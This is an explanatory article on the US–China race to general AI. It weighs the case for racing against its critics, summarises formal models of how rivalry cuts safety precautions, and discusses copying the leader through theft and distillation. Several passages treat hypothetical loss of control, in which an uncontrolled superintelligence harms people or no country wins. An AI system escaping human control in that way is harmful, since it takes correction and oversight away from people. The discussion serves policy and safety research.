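# The race to general AI between the United States and other countries, and the copying of AI know-how

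## What the race argument says and who makes it

The "AI race" is a common name for the competition between countries, chiefly the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Many people use the phrase more narrowly to mean a contest to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A race in the strict sense is one where each side values finishing first and adjusts its speed based on what it believes about the other. Rivalry could then affect safety, because a developer who thinks a rival is close behind has a reason to skip a test it would otherwise run.

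Definitions of AGI vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI at the level of the most competent humans. Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) of AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Much of the race argument concerns the move from AGI to superintelligence. If AGI can do AI research, it can help build its successors, and some writers expect the resulting "intelligence explosion" to take a year or less.

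A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers publish the weights of their models. These models are called "open-weight", and anyone may download and adapt them. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models, and it comes mainly from specialised chips. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Disputes arise when a company does it with another company's model against the owner's terms.

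The United States and China dominate the discussion because they have most of the chips and the strongest models. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by Colin Kahl of Stanford University, puts American firms' share of the world's AI compute at roughly 70 percent and Chinese firms' share at about 10 percent. AGI research is spread more widely than compute. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. But in the race argument, other countries appear mostly as allies of one side or as suppliers. The most important supplier is Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

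### The argument and its authors

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Together, these ideas suggested slowing China down by restricting its supply of chips.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument most fully in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay with a chapter titled "The Free World Must Prevail". Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Amodei published his essay in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled investors with a cheap and capable model. In July the White House's *America's AI Action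 Plan* (2025) opened with the statement that the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and called for fewer restrictions on developers. Politicians from both parties have used similar language. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democrat Chuck Schumer.

The case for racing comes to four premises:

1. General AI gives the country that has it first a large and perhaps lasting advantage.
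2. A rival is trying to get it, or soon will be.
3. The rival's victory would be worse than the risks of haste.
4. Slowing down hands the rival the win.

Aschenbrenner defends all four. Amodei emphasizes denying China chips, so that the lead comes as much from slowing the rival as from moving faster. The White House opens its plan by focusing on market size, saying that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the standards and gain the economic and military benefits. An objection that refutes one of these versions may not apply to another.

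### How large and lasting the advantage would be

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which he says the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 31 tanks, destroyed more than 3,000 and finished the ground war in 100 hours. At a century of progress per decade, a lead of two or three years in AI would be about equal to the coalition's. He also thinks the leader could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before anyone fired them, and that in a fast enough intelligence explosion a lead of months could be decisive. Writers on the subject call such a position a "decisive strategic advantage".

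Amodei is more careful. If China obtained millions of chips, he wrote, the world of 2026–2027 would be bipolar, with powerful AI in both the United States and China, and China might pull ahead by directing more talent and capital to military uses. If China did not get them, the United States and its allies would for a time be the only ones with such models. He saw "at least the possibility" that this lead could last, because AI systems can eventually help make better ones.

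Critics answer that the race has no finish line. Kahl describes competition in several fields at once (frontier models, computing infrastructure, technical standards, AI in factories and weapons) and argues that an edge in one does not carry over to the rest. He thinks a lopsided two-power world is more plausible than a victory for either side. Arbel and Tokson point out that the space race ended with a Moon landing, whereas countries can keep adding military AI capabilities. A country could win for good only by permanently disabling its competitor, whether by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or making a threat grave enough to force lasting submission. Arbel and Tokson argue that if officials intend this, they should say so in public. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years.

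Defenders of racing reply that whoever first builds self-improving AI would win the race. Arbel and Tokson doubt this. They write that technologies usually meet diminishing returns, that hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck, and that a competitor would catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves.

If both countries' AI improves tenfold a year and the follower trails by six months, the follower is at about a third of the leader's level and will still be at a third five years later. The leader's proportional advantage would grow only if the rate of improvement itself rose as the systems got better. That is the strong form of the intelligence explosion, which nobody has yet observed. The lack of a finish line therefore does not refute the premise. A lasting three-to-one advantage might matter a great deal in a war, or hardly at all if the weaker side has nuclear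 weapons.

The disagreement about nuclear weapons is close to pure speculation. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who try to settle it may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson note that many Chinese nuclear systems are not networked, which makes them hard to hack.

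### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues find it "far from clear" that the United States and China are racing at all. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they do not find that China talks or acts as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the picture of China as a rival in such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with an interest in light regulation. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. The Trump administration allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government bent on winning would hardly have done.

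This evidence weakens Aschenbrenner's argument less than it may seem to. He argued that China would make an extraordinary effort "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party recognized the importance of AGI, not that it was already racing in 2024. He also argued that China had the means to make that effort. It could build power stations faster than the United States, make adequate chips at perhaps two to three times the American cost for the same performance, and steal the algorithms. He compared China to Google, which looked hopelessly behind when ChatGPT appeared and was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

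The premise is a conditional prediction about what China will do after it wakes up. Its weakness is that almost nothing China does today could refute it. Rendall and colleagues face a related difficulty, since a secret programme would leave few public traces, and they limit their claim to what China does "in public". They also think China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold, in which case the premise would come true because people had acted on it.

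### Whether losing would be worse than haste

A dictator with superintelligence, Aschenbrenner argues, could make his rule permanent. Robotic police and soldiers would obey without question, so coups and uprisings would become impossible, and near-perfect lie detection would find the dissenters. He does not rest this on the superiority of American values. Nobody knows what the right values are, in his view, and so power should stay with societies that can notice and correct their errors. Amodei likewise fears that a Chinese government with equal AI would face far fewer restraints, at home and abroad. The bluntest version comes from Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, whom Arbel and Tokson quote: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.)

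Two of the dangers in the "triple risk" of Rendall and colleagues' title are familiar from older arms races. The first is that a country may lose the race. The second is that the race may start a war, because AI would shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, might take over part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and would leave each side unsure how strong the other was. The third danger is that people lose control of the AI itself. An uncontrolled superintelligence might harm people without hating them, simply by using up resources they need, and neither country would then have won.

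They give several reasons why a race would make this outcome more likely. It would leave less time, money and staff for alignment research. Secrecy would limit public debate, and rivals would find it harder to work together on safety. And if several developers each judge for themselves what is safe, the least cautious one determines the result for all.

Aschenbrenner grants most of this. He calls the prospect of an intelligence explosion "terrifying", though he believes researchers can solve alignment if they have time to proceed step by step. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely and how bad each outcome is. Suppose a rival's victory would be half as bad as losing control of AI, and racing cuts the chance of that victory by 20 percentage points. Racing is then worth it only if it adds fewer than 10 points to the chance of losing control. Nobody can estimate these numbers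 with confidence. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

The comparison also assumes that victory for one's own side would be good. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, a reply to Amodei on the news site 404 Media, makes a cruder argument. Its writer would choose an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one, but does not accept that these are the only choices.

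### What slowing down would do

Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty in which the United States and China agree to go slower "fanciful". He writes that arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a country gained little by secretly building more. If a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a country could win the race by cheating. He instead proposes that the United States build a "healthy lead" of about two years and use part of it for safety, for example by delaying six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, which a two-month lead would not allow. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for accepting safety rules.

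This plan assumes that China would not start a preventive war as the United States approached superintelligence, and that Washington would treat a safety regime as an important goal once it reached superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues question both assumptions.

Arbel and Tokson object that racing helps to create the rival that the racing country fears. Each country sees the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and invests more in response. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own defence look like a threat to another, and both end up less secure. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. A defender can answer that China would notice the value of AGI anyway as its commercial effects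 became obvious, and Aschenbrenner expects this to happen.

Racing may also help the rival by giving it something to copy. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek had a comparable model. Arbel and Tokson conclude that acceleration by the leader often pulls the followers along. But they admit that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, because these technologies depend on factories and on craft knowledge that is hard to write down.

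Aschenbrenner agrees that AI know-how leaks, and wrote that the key algorithms could pass to a competitor in a one-hour call. He concludes that American laboratories must lock down their secrets at once, while Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing is futile. Their disagreement depends partly on whether security can work. If the secrets cannot be kept, the two-year lead that was supposed to leave time for safety work will not exist. Amodei's plan has the same weak point. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, objected that China could steal the first such models almost immediately, but conceded that it might lack the chips to run them on a competitive scale.

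Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of the three philosophers and political scientists who wrote the triple-risk paper, had earlier argued against the whole policy of racing in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that racing does more harm than its proponents think, by increasing nuclear instability and hurting the prospects for alignment research. Winning may also bring less than proponents expect, since the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. They see cooperation between states, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, as a workable alternative with a much lower risk of catastrophe. Their strongest point is that the best reason to race is to stop an adversary from gaining a decisive advantage, and an agreement that stopped everyone from gaining one would serve that purpose equally well.

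An agreement would do so only if states kept to it, and Aschenbrenner's point about cheating remains a serious difficulty. Rendall and colleagues concede that much depends on whether inspectors could verify an agreement and whether governments would let them in. In the long run, better algorithms may allow developers to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make inspection even harder. Their fallback, which needs no treaty, is for states to share what they learn about alignment. No state gains when its rival loses control of an AI system, so each has an interest in sharing this knowledge, just as the United States shared with the Soviet Union its technology for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

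### Two claims to keep apart

The race argument combines a descriptive claim, that a race lowers safety because developers take less care when they believe a rival is close, with a prescriptive claim that a country should race. Aschenbrenner makes both. He writes that a tight race would leave both sides "forced to throw any caution by the wayside", and concludes that the United States should get far enough ahead to avoid one. Rendall and colleagues start from much the same observation but conclude that the United States should avoid provoking a race. Proof that rivalry lowers safety would not, by itself, show which conclusion is right.

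Researchers can test the descriptive claim. If it is true, developers should cut testing short more often when a foreign rival has just closed the gap than when it is far behind, and people in an experiment should accept more danger when they believe an opponent is near. Identifying the cause is harder. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. A company that rushes out a model may be thinking of a competitor in the same city rather than China. A good test therefore needs moments when foreign pressure changed and domestic pressure did not.

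Observation alone cannot establish the prescriptive claim, because it depends partly on how bad one thinks a rival's victory would be. But the claim also rests on forecasts that could prove wrong. How long a follower takes to reproduce a leader's advance is evidence about how long an advantage lasts. Beijing's response to an American acceleration or a new export control is evidence about whether racing creates the rival. Aschenbrenner also predicts that a country with a comfortable lead will use some of it to improve safety, though he wrote in 2024 that no laboratory had yet shown much willingness to make costly trade-offs of that kind. If leading developers hurry even when nobody is close behind them, a longer lead will not produce the caution he wants.

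## How formal models link a race to safety

Researchers build a formal model of a race by specifying each competitor's goals, options and information, then calculating what each would do if it pursued its goals well. Such a model makes explicit what has to be true for rivalry to lower safety, but it cannot show that real companies or governments behave as modelled. Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

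### How a lead buys safety

In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

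Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. Armstrong and colleagues state the leader's safety level in a few lines. The steps behind it are these:

1. The leader chooses a safety level s. The runner-up can overtake only by going just below s − Δ, because it has to make up its whole deficit by cutting precautions.
2. If it overtakes, its AI succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is its expected payoff.
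3. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the runner-up's expected payoff is (1 − e)s.
4. Overtaking therefore pays only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.
5. The leader's own payoff is s, so it wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the runner-up. It chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and so a 20 percent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of disaster. If the leader with the smaller lead tried to keep its safety level at 0.8, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.7. The runner-up's expected payoff would then be about 0.7, compared with 0.4 if it stayed behind, so it would overtake.

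This is the clearest statement of the claim that a close race is dangerous, and it seems to support Aschenbrenner's case for a "healthy lead". But the model measures the lead on the same scale as safety, and nobody knows how many months a lead of 0.1 represents. The leader in the model also uses its entire lead for precautions because it gains nothing from finishing sooner except victory. A company that earns more from stronger AI, or a government that wants it for its army, has other reasons to hurry.

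Reducing enmity is the other way to make the leader safer. At an enmity of 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough for full safety.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. They assume that chance sets each team's capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in ability matter more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

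| Race | Nobody knows any capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities must allow for every possible opponent, and a small cut in safety is unlikely to decide the race. When capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival knows that it must cut precautions, and close rivals are common. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks only when they are weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Private knowledge is therefore safer than public knowledge in the first row. The order can reverse when enmity and µ are both low, as in the last row.

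The result depends on the rule that the state with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that rule with a probability of winning that rises with a state's lead in performance. The "decisiveness" of the race is how steeply that probability rises. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 5 and a 99 percent chance at a decisiveness of 50.

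In their two-state model, states that discover they are far apart compete less, and states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is larger unless a small lead almost guarantees victory, so public information is usually safer than private information. The warning from 2013 therefore applies mainly to races where a small lead is that decisive. Aschenbrenner and Kahl disagree about whether AI is such a race.

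A larger lead need not be safer, either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when states deploy a technology before they have learned to control its risks. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2021 model by the same group in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A desperate laggard has little to lose. The 2013 formula leaves this out because its runner-up gives up once the leader is far enough ahead.

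### When regulation helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) supposes that developers imitate whoever is doing well, rather than calculating as the teams in the earlier models do. In its simulations, 100 developers race each other in pairs. A race takes many rounds, with a small benefit for winning each round and a large prize at the end. Safe developers take precautions that reduce their payoff in every round. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and work v times as fast, but they lose everything with probability p, and an inspector may catch them. Some developers start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

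If all developers are unsafe, they finish v times sooner but lose their winnings with probability p. When the prize is near and much larger than the income along the way, developers as a group therefore do better with safety if p is above 1 − 1/v. But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v). This threshold is higher because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and shares it only with another unsafe one.

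For developers who gain 50 percent in speed by cutting corners (v = 1.5), the thresholds for the chance of ruin are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, developers play safe without regulation, so it changes nothing. Between 0.33 and 0.78, they all cut corners although they would all be better off playing safe, so regulation helps. Below 0.33, the speed is worth the risk to them, and enforcing safety would lower their average payoff.

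When the prize is far off, the income from each round matters more than winning. Safe developers then take over at risk levels where unsafe ones would win a short race. Han and colleagues also find conditions in which developers are too cautious and encouraging risk would raise welfare. They conclude that a regulator needs to know how long the race will last before choosing a policy.

"Welfare" in this model means the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues confirmed that the thresholds stay the same when a disaster also hurts the other racers, but welfare still excludes people outside the race. A bystander who gets no share of the prize would be unlikely to accept a one-in-three chance of disaster in exchange for faster development. The finding that regulation can do harm therefore applies better when the risk is a failed product than when it is a catastrophe that could kill customers.

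### Two companies and a rising safety threshold

In the 2013 model, competitors choose only once, so they cannot respond to a rival's restraint with restraint of their own. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Once that company is above it, a disaster that ends both companies' profits can happen at any time, and the risk at each moment can increase with the company's distance above the threshold.

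A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as costly as the real, changing rate does:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race, or they may both keep pace with the threshold. Either pattern sustains itself.
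- If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at all times no longer sustains itself, but pacing does.

The two boundaries are amounts of profit growth. A company that races moves faster than the threshold by 1 − g. If both race, each gains profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), and when the danger is smaller than that, both prefer the race. A company that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α. When the danger is between these two amounts, both would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down while the other races.

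In one example, Fudenberg and Koh set α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1, and choose an effective hazard of 0.9. If its rival is committed to racing, a leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down, and this small difference is enough to keep the race going.

Pacing also requires the leader to wait at the threshold while the follower catches up at full speed. Only then do the two move on together. If safety is too far behind, the leader prefers to race and keep its lead. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, but they think the results might extend to the United States and China. In that case, pacing would require the United States to let China catch up, which is the opposite of what Amodei and Aschenbrenner recommend.

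Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model. A company that can develop a system internally before its rival notices can build a lead that the rival's later response will not erase. In the middle range of danger, pacing then survives only if the delay before the rival notices is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in each company could shorten this delay.

This result and the 2013 result on information concern different kinds of knowledge, although they look like opposites. A team in the 2013 model learns how capable its rival is and can only adjust its own risk in response, whereas a company in the 2026 model learns what its rival is doing and can punish it for abandoning restraint. An arrangement that revealed whether a competitor was racing, but not how strong it was, would avoid much of the conflict between the two results. In practice, an inspector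 who can see whether a company is racing will often see how strong it is too.

Trust matters as well as observation. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models companies that can stop but cannot restart. Each company is unsure whether its rival is willing to stop. When both think the other is likely to be unwilling, they always race to disaster, even if both are in fact willing. When trust is high, two willing companies almost always stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make things worse, because each company is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

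### How large the incentive to race might be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the incentive to race. In the model, three American companies each devote a constant share of their compute to capability research during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company also reserves 5 percent of its compute for safety research and uses what remains to serve customers. A catastrophe at any company wipes out the value of all three. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start over a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5.

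Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up. A company will accept one more month of delay only if the month removes enough danger, and Gan calls the required amount a hurdle. If one rule bound all three companies, their hurdle would be 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard per month, which is simply the cost of receiving profits later. A racing company's hurdle is about 8.3 points, with three parts:

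- 0.25 points for the delay in profits.
- 0.5 points because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.
- 7.5 points because a company that arrives earlier takes winning chances from its rivals.

| Case | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
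| Three race, arrival date matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three choose separately, arrival date does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap between the race and the common rule. That figure overstates the contest's own effect, which depends on the order in which the two changes are made. If companies first take into account all the danger they create, the risk falls to 33 percent, and then removing the contest closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The average of the two orders is 65 percent.

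These results describe a scenario, as Gan acknowledges. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that three companies would choose to spend half their compute on research, so the third part of the hurdle is as large as it had to be to explain that assumed speed. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. If that chance is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent, though those estimates do not assume a takeoff at full speed.

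The differences between policies are more interesting than the risk levels themselves. If one company slows to the common-rule pace, its rivals cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound every company. If all companies raise their safety share from 5 to 25 percent, they race faster in response, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. With the same safety effort under a common rule, it would fall to 4 percent. Gan therefore does not expect the race to slow under the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

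In Gan's model, if every company published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow down to the common-rule pace, because each company's research would speed up all of them equally and nobody could get ahead. Theft or distillation might have a similar but weaker effect, since a lead is worth less if rivals can quickly copy it. Gan warns that real releases are late and incomplete, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model omits.

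### If precautions cost little speed

The models assume that caution slows a competitor down or puts it at some other disadvantage. In the 2013 model, a team gives up one point of capability for each point of safety. If it gave up only a quarter of a point, the runner-up would have to cut four times as much safety to make up the same deficit, and the leader's safety level would be the smaller of 1 and 4Δ/e. The lead of 0.1 that gave a safety level of 0.2 would then give 0.8. If precautions didn't slow teams down at all, every team would choose full safety whatever its lead, and rivalry would no longer affect safety.

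Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that safety may partly pay for itself, because customers prefer products that work, accidents damage a company's reputation, and lawsuits and new regulation are expensive. But they think these incentives are weaker in AI than in other industries, because customers can rarely judge how safe a complex model is and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it.

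The assumption is therefore probably false for much everyday reliability work and true for precautions against rare disasters, such as a long test before release that no customer will notice. A race could improve everyday reliability while it weakens those precautions, and figures for total safety spending would not show the difference.

### If the winner does not take everything

Sharing the prize has the same effect as reducing enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the 2013 model a pledge that the winner will give away part of its profits. If the winner gives half to causes that every competitor values as highly as its own success, an enmity of 0.5 acts like one of 0.25, and the lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. If it gives 80 percent, the same lead is enough for full safety.

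Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain from joining such a pledge, and gain most when the race is most dangerous. But the pledge is hard to enforce, because a company with enormous profits might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A pledge between countries would have no court to enforce it. Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a share of the peaceful benefits is a pledge of this kind, and it would reassure Chinese leaders only if they believed it.

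The prize may also be smaller than racers think. Askell and colleagues note that companies that enter a market late can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. But they still expect companies to hurry, even in a race without an end point like the one Kahl describes, especially when the gap between them is small.

The extreme results depend on a winner-takes-all prize. In Gan's model, companies cut their research from 50 to 8 percent of compute when the arrival date matters half as much. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the general warning against knowing a rival's strength no longer holds without such a prize.

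### If a country is not a single actor

Every model here treats each competitor as a single decision-maker. When applied to countries, the models treat the United States as one team, although several American companies compete with one another. In Gan's model, three companies produce a 75 percent chance of catastrophe even without a foreign rival.

The claim that a longer lead over China would make American developers more careful fails in this model when the leading company's closest rival is also American. Suppose one American company leads another by 0.1 and the best Chinese company by 0.4, with an enmity of 0.5 between all of them. Its safety level is then 0.2, limited by its lead over the nearest competitor. Extending the lead over China from 0.4 to 0.8 does not change that level.

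A longer lead over China still makes the leader safer if American companies mind losing to each other much less than a Chinese company minds losing to them. Armstrong and colleagues use one level of enmity for all teams but mention that it could vary between them. If the second American company has an enmity of only 0.1 towards the leader, it has no reason to overtake even a fully safe leader. The Chinese company then limits the leader's safety to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and a longer lead over China raises that limit. Merging the American companies into one national programme would have the same effect by removing the domestic race, but the programme could use its lead for something other than safety.

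## What a lagging country could do

A lagging country has more options than most race models include. In those models, a competitor that is behind can only take more risks or accept defeat. A real country can also copy the leader, give its own AI models away, or concentrate on using AI rather than building the best systems. It can sabotage the leader's work or attack the leader openly. It can also bargain for a halt or accept the leader's protection. Each option changes how cautious the leader can be.

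### Rushing to catch up

Cutting safety needs no spies, allies or treaty. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that even an enormous danger would not deter countries from it. Two countries can each deploy AGI, which is worth V to the winner and costs I to build. It is safe with probability π. If it is not, both countries lose D. When the winner takes everything, each country compares two payoffs:

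- Deploying first gives πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- Letting the rival deploy first gives −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A country prefers to deploy first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. But deployment is worth its risks only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range between these two conditions the "suicide region", because countries there deploy even though they expect a net loss.

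Suppose that π is 0.5, I is 1 and D is 10. Countries then race once V exceeds 2, although deployment is worth its risks only once V exceeds 12. At a V of 6, a country loses 3 on average if it deploys first and 5 if its rival does. If D rises to 100, the first threshold stays at 2 and the second rises to 102, so the suicide region between them grows with the danger.

The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, so waiting prevents nothing. Suppose instead that if the first country waits, the rival deploys with probability q. With V at 6, waiting is better if q is below 0.6 when D is 10, or below 0.96 when D is 100. A larger catastrophe therefore encourages restraint, provided each side sees some chance that the other will hold back.

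*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, allows for this possibility. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the paper's model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or pause. Racing adds 0.15 points of capability, but a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The loss from a catastrophe is a multiple of the value of a safe win.

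If the loser gets nothing, and a lead of 0.1 gives a 73 percent chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, their formulas produce these stable outcomes:

| Cost of catastrophe | No lead | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 3 | Both pause or both race | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
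| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause |

A leader with a lead of 0.3 can pause and still have an 82 percent chance of beating a laggard that races. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5 to 18 percent, and its recklessness does harm only if it wins. A laggard therefore becomes harder to restrain as it falls further behind. Between equals, a joint pause can hold once a catastrophe would be about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, but with a lead of 0.3 it must be about 3.9 times as bad. If the loser still gets 30 percent of the benefit, a joint pause is easier to sustain, and the threshold for equals falls to 0.8.

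The long lead still reduces the total danger. The chance of catastrophe is about 3 percent when only the laggard races, compared with 15 percent when both countries do. This supports Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy lead, but caution is easy for the leader in the model because pausing doesn't mean giving up the prize. Even if both countries pause, one eventually wins safely. A halt that might last for decades would be harder to accept.

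Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence shows concern, but it does not show that any government thinks a catastrophe would be several times as bad as victory would be good.

### Copying the leader

A lagging country can make its AI more capable without cutting safety by copying the leader. It could read published research, hire the leader's engineers, steal model weights, or train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation).

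Armstrong and colleagues left copying out of their 2013 model, but it is simple to add because they set the leader's safety equal to its lead divided by enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, copying that halves a lead of 0.4 lowers the leader's safety from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 60 percent. Copying may do no harm if the lead was very long to begin with, since halving a lead of 1.2 leaves 0.6, which is still enough for full safety.

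However, a lagging country that can copy has less need to gamble. Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He writes that China might choose to be a "fast follower" and let the United States reach AGI first because China expects to make better use of the technology. China would then prioritize espionage, and attacking American laboratories would be counterproductive.

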